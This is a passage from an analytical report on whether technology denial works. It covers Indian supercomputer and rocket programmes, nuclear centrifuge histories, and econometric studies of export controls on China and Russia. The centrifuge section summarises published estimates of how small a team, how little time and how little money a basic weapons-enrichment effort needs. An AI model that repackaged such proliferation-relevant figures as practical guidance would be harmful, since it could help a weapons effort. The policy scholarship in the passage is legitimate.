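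| Main foreign content | American design for the first large model | Processors | Russian design as a model |

The two Indian cases differ greatly, mostly because of what the engineers had to make themselves. C-DAC combined parts that other companies had already perfected. Inmos had spent years and a lot of money developing the transputer, and C-DAC got the benefit of that work for the price of the chips. ISRO had to get the rocket engine itself to work.

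Integrators can also make up for quality with quantity. If one processor is too slow, an engineer can add more and write software to divide the work among them, with some loss of efficiency. Engineers can't compensate in a similar way for a rocket engine pump that seizes up. The pump's turbine runs on hot gas a short distance from hydrogen at about −253°C, and its shaft spins at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute. The seals, bearings, welds and metals all have to survive those conditions together, and engineers can rarely learn how to achieve this from drawings alone.

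Mistakes in component work, such as building a rocket engine, also take much longer to fix. A computer engineer who finds a fault can replace a board or rewrite a program and try again the same day. When ISRO's engine failed in April 2010, the engineers had only radio data to work from because the rocket had sunk in the sea, and almost four years passed before the engine's next flight. At that rate, a team gets only two or three attempts in a decade. More money can pay for extra ground tests, but those cannot reproduce every flight condition.

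Building a system from purchased parts is therefore the quickest way to get around a refusal, as long as someone still sells the parts. To stop PARAM, the United States would have had to persuade Britain to restrict an ordinary commercial chip, and then do the same for every substitute. Tighter American controls on complete supercomputers would not have stopped it. If the chip and its substitutes had been restricted, C-DAC would have faced a problem more like ISRO's, because no Indian company could make a comparable processor.

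## Comparisons across many nuclear programmes

Comparing many states helps show how often denied states succeed and which causes matter most, which the histories of France and India alone cannot show. The comparison includes states that failed, as well as similar states that did and did not get foreign help. The evidence is still limited, because only ten states have built nuclear weapons and a result can depend on two or three of them.

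### Centrifuges built without help

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving a higher proportion of the rare uranium-235 near the centre. One machine separates very little, so an enrichment plant connects thousands in a cascade. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why suppliers have tried hard to control the technology.

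*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) uses the history of centrifuges in twenty countries to argue that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thought policymakers had drawn their lessons from a few recent black-market cases, so he went back to the 1950s. He also used previously secret American and British studies and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries.

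Kemp gives many of the figures in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*. Seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines that export controls barely affect. Fourteen developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Getting a basic centrifuge ready for mass production took an average of 25 months, give or take 11. The American and British teams each had at most 15 technical staff and took about 15 months, using equipment like that of a college workshop today. Australia took almost six years to get a cascade working, but its team started with three people and never had more than six.

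Mass production would need more people but less skill. Kemp estimates that 5,000 basic centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one simple bomb. A workshop with 15 to 30 workers might build them in a year at 20 a day. At the price a German firm quoted in 1959, about $1,800 each in 2012 dollars, the machines would cost $9 million, although the building, pipes and control systems might cost more. Export controls cover finished rotor tubes and the electrical drives that spin them. But most countries could make the tubes themselves, and British engineers drove their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

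Two years is surprisingly short compared with the two decades India needed for its cryogenic engine. The main reason is probably that a team can quickly build another small centrifuge after wrecking one.

Accounts of Kemp's study give different totals. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that he had studied 21 programmes, and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the same number. His article refers to twenty countries, so presumably one country had two programmes. The figure of fourteen covers only the countries that succeeded without foreign help. Six countries on Kemp's list dealt with black-market suppliers (Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and South Africa), which leaves fourteen. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives thirteen without explaining the difference. He may have excluded Brazil, which also seems to have had help from German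 engineers.

Fourteen out of twenty is not a success rate, because Kemp started from countries that had acquired centrifuges. His list would leave out a state that tried and gave up early. It does include Libya, although Kemp says in a note that its programme never succeeded.

Programmes developed "without foreign assistance" could also draw on foreign knowledge. Almost all the independent programmes that began in the 1960s and 1970s started from reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on Soviet centrifuges as a prisoner of war. The United States hired him to rebuild the Soviet machine in Virginia and published his results between 1958 and 1960. It then tried to classify centrifuge research throughout the West, but the most useful documents were already in libraries.

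Most of these programmes also began before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, so they were not a test of strict export controls. Kemp's argument therefore depends less on the programmes' historical success than on how little a basic centrifuge requires. He told MIT News that technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering advanced beyond what a centrifuge needs.

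American forecasts from the 1960s were less optimistic about poor countries. National Security Archive (2012) published two studies by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1960 the company estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges. It expected a non-industrial country such as Egypt to need about eight years and outside help. These estimates include building a plant, so they are compatible with Kemp's two years for a design.

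In 1964 Union Carbide revised its estimate of how long an industrial country would need to develop centrifuges to eight years, or five if the country knew about American work. By that estimate, secrecy added about three years. The company thought non-industrial countries could not develop centrifuges on their own. Kemp would answer that a country starting today has better machine tools, desktop computers and far more published research.

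Kemp's history also includes some evidence that dependence on foreign suppliers creates independent industries. The United States promoted light-water reactors because they are poor at making weapons-grade plutonium. These reactors run on enriched uranium, however, and in the 1950s and 1960s countries could in practice buy it only from major nuclear powers. West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and others then started centrifuge programmes, at least nominally to supply themselves. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared it could not meet demand, which made self-sufficiency look more important. Although the United States was not trying to deny anyone fuel, the interruption gave its customers much the same incentive to enrich their own uranium as deliberate denial would have.

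### Whether foreign help predicts a bomb

If supply no longer mattered, states that received help with sensitive nuclear technology would be no more likely to get the bomb than similar states that did not. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. It counted help as sensitive only if it involved weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Twelve states received such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, as did six of the other 144 or so countries.

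Kroenig then used a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the chance that a state without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, sensitive help raised the risk by 711%, or about eightfold. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%.

These estimates are very imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range for the main result of about 2 to 28 times the risk. The result remains statistically significant if Kroenig drops any one of the three successful recipients, but not if he drops two. Some of the coding is also debatable. Kroenig presents Egypt as a state that failed because suppliers kept turning it down, yet he lists it as a recipient of French help with reprocessing in 1980.

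It is also hard to tell whether the help caused the bombs, because the most determined states presumably look hardest for suppliers. Kroenig tried to address this by matching recipients to similar states that got no help, and the estimated effect rose to more than 1,200%. However, he could match states only on things he could measure, such as wealth and rivalries, and he could not measure a government's determination.

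Industrial capacity mattered even more than help. States that made their own steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity were about thirty times more likely to acquire the bomb than similar states below that threshold. This fits the idea that absorptive capacity determines who can overcome a denial. Jo and Gartzke (2007), whose data Kroenig partly used, found that technical capacity and security threats help to predict whether a state starts a weapons programme, while economic capacity, security threats and domestic politics help to predict whether it acquires a weapon.

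Researchers disagree about whether ordinary civilian nuclear help makes states more likely to get the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) uses data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements and finds that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Kroenig found that states with foreign help in building a reactor were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb, although this result was statistically significant only in some versions of his model. He was among the scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010).

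Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since Fuhrmann used many kinds of cooperation agreement and Kroenig recorded only whether a state had ever received help with a reactor. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign civilian agreements as cover, in which case the agreements would predict weapons without causing them.

Some foreign help may slow a programme down. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from a Dutch contractor. Montgomery explains in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the plans were incomplete and described a complicated machine that its European owners had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler centrifuge and, by Kemp's estimate, took six years to develop the stolen design, compared with an average of two years for home-grown designs. Khan later sold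 the same design to Iran and Libya, which had similar trouble with it. The purchases also exposed the buyers, because American and British intelligence agencies had infiltrated his network.

Chinese help was much more useful to Pakistan. According to Kroenig, China supplied a proven bomb design, and its technicians stayed until a Pakistani enrichment plant was fully working. Kemp finds that the only foreign helpers who clearly sped up a centrifuge programme were the experienced German engineers who advised Iraq and South Africa. A supplier that wants to slow a rival would therefore probably achieve more by restricting its engineers' help than by withholding old blueprints.

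### Programmes that failed or stopped

The political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why so few states have nuclear weapons when so many could build them. By his 2012 count, all seven states that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

Hymans mainly blames management. Many later projects belonged to rulers who interfered with their scientists, for example by setting impossible deadlines or promoting people for loyalty. But suppliers also tightened their rules in the 1970s, so simply comparing dates cannot separate the two causes. Each probably made the other's effects worse, as the embargo and central planning did in Soviet computing. Kemp told MIT News that technology controls can add to the problems of a state that already manages research badly.

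Libya is the clearest case of bad management. It received centrifuge technology and a bomb design from Khan's network, and its programme went undetected for about 16 years. Kemp says it failed largely because the country could not organise stable development work. Libya gave up the programme in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions and better relations with the West. Because Libya had suppliers, its failure is weak evidence about the effect of denial.

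Iraq is harder to classify. Italy helped it with reprocessing in the 1970s, and Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then spent billions of dollars on uranium enrichment. It tried centrifuges, lasers and chemical methods before settling on electromagnets, which the United States had used during the Second World War. Export controls and poor organisation may both have slowed the programme, but the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it before it produced a bomb. Foreign inspectors learned of the centrifuge programme only after the war.

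A state that imports a complete facility may be unable to replace it. North Korea is believed to have supplied Syria's reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007, and Kemp says Syria did not have the skills to rebuild it. Iraq had enough expertise of its own to change methods after the bombing of its Osirak reactor, and Kemp thinks the attack strengthened its determination.

Taiwan and South Korea had capable engineers and orderly governments, so they might well have succeeded. Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor similar to the one that produced India's first plutonium, and French companies helped Taiwan with reprocessing. The United States pressed Taiwan to dismantle its reprocessing work in the 1970s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected with evidence that secret work had continued, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor. South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing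 plant from France but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States threatened their alliance and the financing of a power reactor.

Both governments, unlike India's, depended on the United States for protection. Kemp says that pressure has worked mainly on states in this position and notes that it failed with Pakistan and Iran. Denial was part of the pressure on South Korea, since the plant never arrived, but Seoul backed down because of what else it could lose.

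Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that this kind of pressure works better than its record suggests. New American laws in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions on would-be nuclear states credible. States with close ties to the United States had a lot to lose and mostly did not start weapons programmes after that. The governments that still started them were isolated and could withstand sanctions, so the sanctions Washington imposed usually failed. Miller supports this with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the Taiwanese and South Korean cases. His evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe a programme a government decided not to start, but it suggests that a list of known programmes leaves out the states that pressure affected most.

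### Supply in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combines denial with an offer. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate towards disarmament. A state that cheats therefore risks losing supplies it relies on, a deterrent that disappears under a complete embargo.

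Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jenkins counts only nine known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work while members, and says that all except Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. His count apparently leaves out North Korea, which joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In Kroenig's data, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. States that received foreign help building reactors were no more likely to acquire them, and Kroenig suggests this may be because they gave up the weapons option under the treaty in exchange for that help. But states that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason not to sign, so the treaty's effect is probably smaller than the correlation implies.

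Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that supplying a country can restrain it. A nuclear power industry gives a country more of the skills it would need for a bomb, but it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging to the country. The United States has used this leverage explicitly. It required the United Arab Emirates in a 2009 agreement, and later Taiwan, to give up making their own nuclear fuel in exchange for American cooperation, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

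Centrifuges strain this bargain because a member can lawfully build an enrichment plant for reactor fuel and later use it for weapons. One proposal is for several countries to own each plant jointly, but Kemp objects that the host government could still seize it and produce enough material for weapons within days. Another is to guarantee fuel supplies to states that give up enrichment. Kemp doubts this would attract the states that matter, since most countries can already buy fuel on the market, and those that fear political interference there would not trust an international guarantee either.

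### Testing the Takshashila framework

The Takshashila Institution's 2026 framework, by contrast, treats nuclear technology as the model of successful denial. Goswami rates suppliers by how much of the supply chain they control and how well they cooperate. He calls the result an "Iron Gate" when both are high, and puts nuclear technology in this category. He says the barriers around enrichment and reactors were "extraordinarily hard to get around", but Kemp reached nearly the opposite conclusion about enrichment.

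Kemp and Goswami are partly describing different equipment. Kemp accepts that export controls still limit high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and they may well block a country that wants a reactor or a modern commercial enrichment plant. But a government that wants only a few bombs can use basic centrifuges, and suppliers do not control the materials for those. By Goswami's own criteria, the basic centrifuge therefore belongs in the category he calls the "Paper Wall", where suppliers cooperate well but control little of the supply chain.

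The framework also rates the target by its research capability and its access to other partners. Goswami calls Iraq in the 1980s a "total win" for denial because it had "no real labs or partners". Yet Iraq had Italian and German help, and his account of the win includes military intervention as well as export controls. Libya also fits the framework badly, because it had weak research and a willing supplier, as Goswami says Pakistan did, but only Pakistan got the bomb. The framework does not measure how well a government runs a project or how much it wants the result, and those factors seem to explain the difference better.

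India mastered the whole fuel cycle while the Iron Gate was supposedly shut, which is a problem for the strong version of the idea, as Goswami partly acknowledges. Even his best example of a barrier therefore delayed a capable state for a long time but did not keep it out.

### States that could and states that did

Ten of the twenty countries on Kemp's list have built nuclear weapons. The other ten, which include Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden, are not known to have done so. Nine of the ten nuclear powers made their first bombs with plutonium or with uranium enriched without centrifuges. Pakistan used centrifuges but had foreign help, so no country that developed centrifuges entirely on its own has used them to make its first bomb.

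Controls on centrifuges cannot explain this restraint, because these countries already had the machines. Kemp thinks most of them are satisfied that they could build a bomb if they needed one, and value their economic and security ties too much to go further. Montgomery similarly says that Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany explored nuclear weapons but had no clear motive to continue. A prediction based on the number of countries with centrifuges would have given more than twice as many nuclear powers as the nine that exist today.

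## Trade cut-offs as natural experiments

Comparisons of nuclear programmes cannot fully separate the effect of foreign supply from the effect of a government's determination. Trade records can partly solve this problem. When a government blocks the sale of some goods but not others, economists can compare thousands of firms that lost a supplier with similar firms that did not. They call this a natural experiment because a law or a war, rather than a researcher, has sorted the firms into groups.

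Studies of trade cut-offs need a comparison group because firms also change for other reasons. In 2019 the US put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. But its spending had been growing faster before the listing. It rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, or by about 19% a year up to 2018, compared with about 12% a year afterwards. Huawei's figures alone don't show whether the listing raised or lowered its spending.

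### How difference-in-differences works

Most researchers in this field use a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, firms hit by an embargo go from 10 patents a year to 16, while similar firms that escaped it go from 8 to 11. The estimated effect is

effect = (16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 patents a year

The second bracket estimates the counterfactual, the growth the affected firms would have had without the embargo. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have grown in parallel without the embargo. Researchers can't check this directly, so they look at whether the groups grew in parallel in the years before it.

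The estimate is always relative to the comparison group. If affected firms hire engineers away from comparison firms, patents rise in the first group and fall in the second, so the estimate is positive even if the country invents no more than before. If the cut-off alarms the comparison firms and they start inventing too, the estimate is too low.

### Chinese importers after the 2007 rule

Liu and colleagues' study is the one that critics of denial can most justifiably cite. It covers a 2007 US rule that required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The first draft, in July 2006, listed 77 classes of physical goods. After public comments and a review, the Commerce Department dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included jet engines, machine tools, telecoms equipment and lasers.

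Liu and colleagues counted a Chinese firm as affected if it had imported any of the 59 controlled classes before 2007, and compared it with firms that had imported only the dropped goods. They followed both groups until 2013 using customs records, company surveys and patent filings. The rule covered only military uses, but many American exporters could not tell which Chinese buyers had ties to the army and avoided sales that might get them into trouble.

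| Outcome for affected firms | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

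The share of firms doing any R&D rose sharply within two years of the rule, and the increase in patenting lasted at least six years. This timing is useful evidence because economic models give little indication of how fast denied countries react. Firms that had applied for patents before 2007 increased their patenting most, as expected if absorptive capacity matters. Private firms account for the measured response, but the sample contains too few state-owned firms to show much about how they responded.

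The percentages for R&D and patents look larger than the underlying changes. Before 2007, only 32% of the firms reported any R&D and 12% applied for a patent in a typical year. The rule raised these shares by 3.6 and 2.8 percentage points. Because so many firms started at zero, the percentage change in the average depends heavily on how researchers treat the zeros. The direction of these results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

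Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese companies that supplied controlled types of goods to the affected importers. These suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, while their other patenting did not change significantly. The increase was from a tiny base and amounts to about 0.07 applications per firm a year, or one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers.

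The supplier result is also uncertain because the tax invoices that identify who supplied whom begin only in 2014, and Liu and colleagues assumed that the same links had existed earlier. A company that developed a substitute in 2010 and then won an affected importer as a customer would be counted as having supplied it all along. Some of the increase may therefore come from successful inventors becoming suppliers.

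The results for importers partly hold up under two stricter tests. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a comparison firm that had been very similar before 2007, the effects on patents remained statistically significant, but the effect on R&D did not. When they instead weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier history matched that of the affected firms, the increase in R&D spending held up, but the increase in total patents did not. Patents related to the controlled goods rose in both tests, so that increase is probably the most reliable finding.

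In the second test, firms' purchases from the US clearly fell, but the total value of controlled goods they bought abroad did not fall significantly. This also casts some doubt on how much the firms had lost. Some importers may have replaced American machines with German or Japanese ones. If so, they were responding to a higher price or a worse product rather than to a full denial.

A more basic doubt is that Chinese policy may explain part of the increase. In 2006 the Chinese government launched a fifteen-year plan to promote domestic technology. The comparison removes the plan's effect only if the plan helped both groups of firms equally. But the US government had chosen the 59 classes mainly for their military value, and Chinese officials may well have favoured the same goods. Liu and colleagues controlled for local policies, state ownership and tariffs, but these controls may not capture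 support aimed at particular technologies.

### From more patents to a working industry

Patents measure effort better than they measure capability. To check whether firms were merely copying foreign inventions, Liu and colleagues counted only the applications that the patent office later granted, and these also rose. But a company can hold a valid patent on a part of a jet engine without being able to build the engine. The study does not measure whether any Chinese firm began to make a controlled product, let alone one as good as the American original. The firms' sales and capital fell slightly, though the drop in sales is only weakly significant, so by 2013 the extra research had not visibly made them larger. Liu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the response will last or raise productivity.

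Even if denial speeds up a firm's progress, the firm may not catch up, because the leaders keep improving too. Suppose a denied firm and its foreign rival start with equally good products, and the rival's product gets 20% better every year. The denied firm's product would have improved by 10% a year without the denial, but improves by 14% with it, which would be measured as a 40% increase in its rate of progress in a difference-in-differences study. After ten years the denial has backfired, because the firm's product is 60% as good as the rival's instead of 42%, but the firm has still fallen behind.

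Popular accounts tend to claim more than the research shows. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen 2026) presents the research as a warning that controls can spur the breakthroughs they are meant to stop. The underlying study supports the milder claim that firms that lost American inputs invented more than similar firms that did not. This comparison does not show that sanctions caused a national surge, since patenting was growing rapidly in both groups.

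### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

A much older case can be used to test the effect on production itself. The British invented mechanised cotton spinning, and in 1803 French spinners could not compete with British yarn. During the Napoleonic Wars, the fighting and Napoleon's ban on British goods pushed British trade off the direct routes to northern Europe and onto longer ones, many through the south. British yarn became much harder to get in the north of the French Empire than in the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) uses this accidental geographic difference to compare regions under the same government.

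The better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity between 1803 and 1815 than the more exposed regions. They kept this lead long after the wars and had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century. In a 2014 version of the study, Juhász added that in 1850 France and Belgium, both inside the blockade, had larger spinning industries than continental countries that had not been protected from British trade. This suggests that countries would not simply have adopted the machines without protection.

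This is better evidence than patents, because a region with more working spindles can produce more yarn. It also most clearly supports the argument that a protected market lets newcomers survive until they can compete. France kept most British cotton goods out for decades after the peace, so its spinners did not have to compete with the British at home. But French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after 1815, according to an early abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, and import barriers alone cannot explain that growth.

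The blockade, however, shielded French spinners from British competition while leaving them with their machinery. Britain banned exports of textile machinery, but the designs had reached France well before the wars. The blockade kept out finished yarn, which Britain was eager to sell. The equivalent for AI chips would be if China already had the best chipmaking machines and stopped importing Nvidia's products. Denying the machines as well is closer to the case of India's cryogenic engine, which took over twenty years to develop.

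Juhász warned against applying the result to modern policy. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that infant-industry arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier. Multinational firms can also now move technology and people between countries much more easily. This may let a country reach the frontier faster without protection, but a country denied technology loses some of that help.

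### Rare earths and the users of a scarce input

In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, lighting, catalysts and electronics. China was almost the world's only seller. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the restrictions in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

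In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues measured how heavily each manufacturing industry depended on rare earths and how hard each metal was to replace. They then compared more and less dependent industries before and after 2010. They also searched patents worldwide for inventions that use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them, using a language model to identify the relevant ones. Such patenting surged outside China. Toyota, Honda, Tesla and other companies announced efforts to make products with fewer rare earths or none.

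The dependent industries also exported more, although their inputs had become more expensive. Between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average increased its annual export growth by 0.35 percentage points more than the average industry did. That adds up to about 3% more exports after eight years. The effect was larger in Europe and Japan, and China, where rare earths remained plentiful, had no similar growth. Using a calibrated economic model, Alfaro and colleagues estimate that the new technology offset almost all of other countries' economic losses.

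For critics of denial, this is probably the best modern case of a restriction that backfired. Its relevance to chips depends on how foreign firms adapted. Mostly they learned to use less of the rare earths, which is a different problem from learning to produce them. Other countries have built up some supply of their own, and China's share of the world's mining is now about 60%, but it still does about 90% of the processing. In April 2025, fifteen years after the first shock, China still had enough control over supply to restrict exports of seven rare earths and of rare-earth magnets.

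The countries that were cut off were also unusually capable. They included Japan, Germany and the United States, which had many of the world's best materials scientists and could buy almost everything else they needed.

### Russian firms under sanctions

Russia has faced two rounds of sanctions since 2014, and economists have reached nearly opposite conclusions about them. After Russia annexed Crimea, Western governments sanctioned particular companies. Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, used data on more than 600,000 Russian firms from 2014 to 2020. The sanctioned firms ended up with 35% more capital and 21% more revenue than the comparison firms. In a 2023 version of the paper, the gain in capital is 38%.

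The Russian government caused this odd result by giving the targets subsidies, contracts and loans worth more than they had lost. As the study's title suggests, the country did not share in the firms' gain. Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, likewise found that companies cut off from Western lending shrank less than their unsanctioned peers. Both studies mostly concern money and political protection, so they offer little evidence on whether firms can replace a foreign technology. They do show that judging a sanction by the size of the companies it names can be misleading.

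After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 35 countries banned exports that had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, combined the lists of banned goods with Russian customs records and the accounts of more than two million firms. The lists differed somewhat from country to country, so the researchers could compare banned and permitted imports of the same product.

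Imports of banned products from the countries that banned them fell by 55% relative to permitted trade. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150%. About two-thirds of that increase was goods made by firms in the sanctioning countries and sent on by middlemen, probably often illegally. Few of the extra goods were substitutes made in the friendlier countries. Leakage offset only about half of the loss, and total imports of the banned products fell by 27%.

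Russian firms that had depended on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and the loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022. Science and technology firms lost about 20%. Egorov and colleagues found no sign that Russian competitors had picked up the lost business, as would be expected if domestic producers were replacing the imports. The value of the state contracts won by the affected firms also fell by 31%, so the government did not rescue them through procurement.

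The different outcomes of the two rounds fit the economic argument that what foreign states withhold matters a great deal. A government can replace the credit its firms lose, but replacing a specialised machine requires someone who can make one. But the second study covers less than two years and does not measure research. In China, patenting rose for years after the 2007 rule while sales fell slightly, so Russian firms could in principle be learning even as they lose revenue. Russia's war also draws away workers and engineers who might otherwise develop substitutes.

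### Chinese firms on the Entity List

From 2018 the US added Chinese organisations to the Entity List much faster than before, 411 of them by the end of 2022. Economists who have compared the listed firms with similar unlisted ones disagree even about whether innovation rose or fell.

*Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that being placed on the U.S. Entity List stimulated innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more patent applications and R&D between 2017 and 2022 at companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges, mainly those facing strong competition and high costs.

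By contrast, *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 filed 9.9% fewer patents than firms in the same sector with a similar patent history. The gap was 14.0% after an adjustment for patent quality, based on how often later patents cite them.

The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After listing, these firms had fewer American co-inventors on their patents. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents in total, mainly because more of them filed at all. The decline was smaller for firms with the most earlier patents. This supports the view that technology denial harms firms mainly by cutting off knowledge, and that firms with enough knowledge of their own can absorb the loss.

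Cao and colleagues also traced effects on firms that the US had not listed. Chinese patenting fell in fields that build on the listed firms' technology and rose modestly in fields that supply technology to those firms. The suppliers of controlled goods also patented more after the 2007 rule, so two quite different studies suggest that denial encourages companies further up the supply chain. A country needs these companies to make its own machines and materials, but a modest rise in patents leaves them a long way from doing so.

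Hayakawa and Yang offer an explanation for some of the disagreement. Several studies measure R&D as a share of a firm's total assets, which rises if the assets shrink. Using data on publicly traded companies from 2015 to 2022, they found that listing reduced total assets by about 6% in the first year and had no significant effect on R&D spending. In one of their checks, the fall in assets disappeared, along with any sign of an increase in R&D.

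The problem could be much larger than 6% suggests. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), which includes private companies and follows firms for longer, estimates that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. If a firm's assets shrink by 36% and its R&D budget stays the same, its R&D as a share of assets rises by 56%.

| Study | Effect of listing on research | Other effects |
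|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Innovation rose | |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List* | Patents and R&D rose | |
| Cao and colleagues | Patents fell 9.9% | Fewer American co-inventors |
| Hayakawa and Yang | No significant change in R&D | Assets −6%, subsidies +23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Not measured | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |

Albertson and colleagues conclude that the controls make Chinese firms smaller but do not, on average, put them out of business. Their evidence that firms survive is weak. They could use only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, and they required each to have at least three years of data after its listing, which would exclude any firm that collapsed within a year or two.

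Subsidies make the R&D results harder to interpret, because R&D might have fallen without them. Hayakawa and Yang found that government support for listed firms rose by about 23%, mostly for those the US government treats most strictly. Firms under looser review built up inventories instead, presumably because they feared tighter rules. In both cases, a firm's research budget could look stable for a year or two before the denial took full effect.

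The effects of listing are also hard to measure because Washington does not choose companies at random. Hayakawa and Yang found that it tends to list productive firms that already receive large subsidies. Matching helps only if a similar unlisted firm exists, and no Chinese company closely resembles Huawei. Hayakawa and Yang's sample excludes Huawei because its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. An average across listed firms can therefore miss the company that matters most to a country's independence.

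Some evidence also suggests that the restrictions reduced the flow of foreign knowledge into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields that US restrictions affected with fields they did not. American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in the affected fields. Chinese applicants did not file significantly fewer patents at home, but they filed fewer abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less there. Patents are public, so Chinese engineers can still read those that Americans file elsewhere, and the loss of knowledge is probably smaller than the fall in filings. The drop may matter more as a sign that American companies were bringing less of their newest technology to China.

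On balance, the evidence that listing increases research is weaker than the evidence that the 2007 rule did, and the two results need not conflict. The 2007 rule made certain goods hard to buy, while Chinese firms could still hire, sell and collaborate abroad. Listing can damage all of a firm's American relationships at once. Contrary to what Goswami expects, a narrow denial may therefore be more likely than a broad one to provoke research, because it leaves the target more means to respond.

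Few of these studies provide much evidence about the controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines that began in October 2022. Their data mostly end around then, and the newer controls apply to all of China. Few comparable Chinese firms are unaffected, so economists lack a comparison group and have to look at what the industry produces instead.

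## China's chip industry since 2019

China's chip industry is the biggest current test of technology denial, although the denial has always been partial. The US and its allies stopped selling China the best AI chips and the best lithography machines, but they kept selling it most other chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies now make kinds of chips they had to buy abroad in 2019, and they make nearly all of the advanced ones on Dutch machines.

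### The controls, from one company to a whole industry

On 16 May 2019 the US put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The listing left a large gap because the best of the chips Huawei designed were made by TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, in Taiwan and mostly outside American jurisdiction. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the controls to certain foreign-made goods if the supplier knew they were going to Huawei. TSMC, which relies on American tools, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

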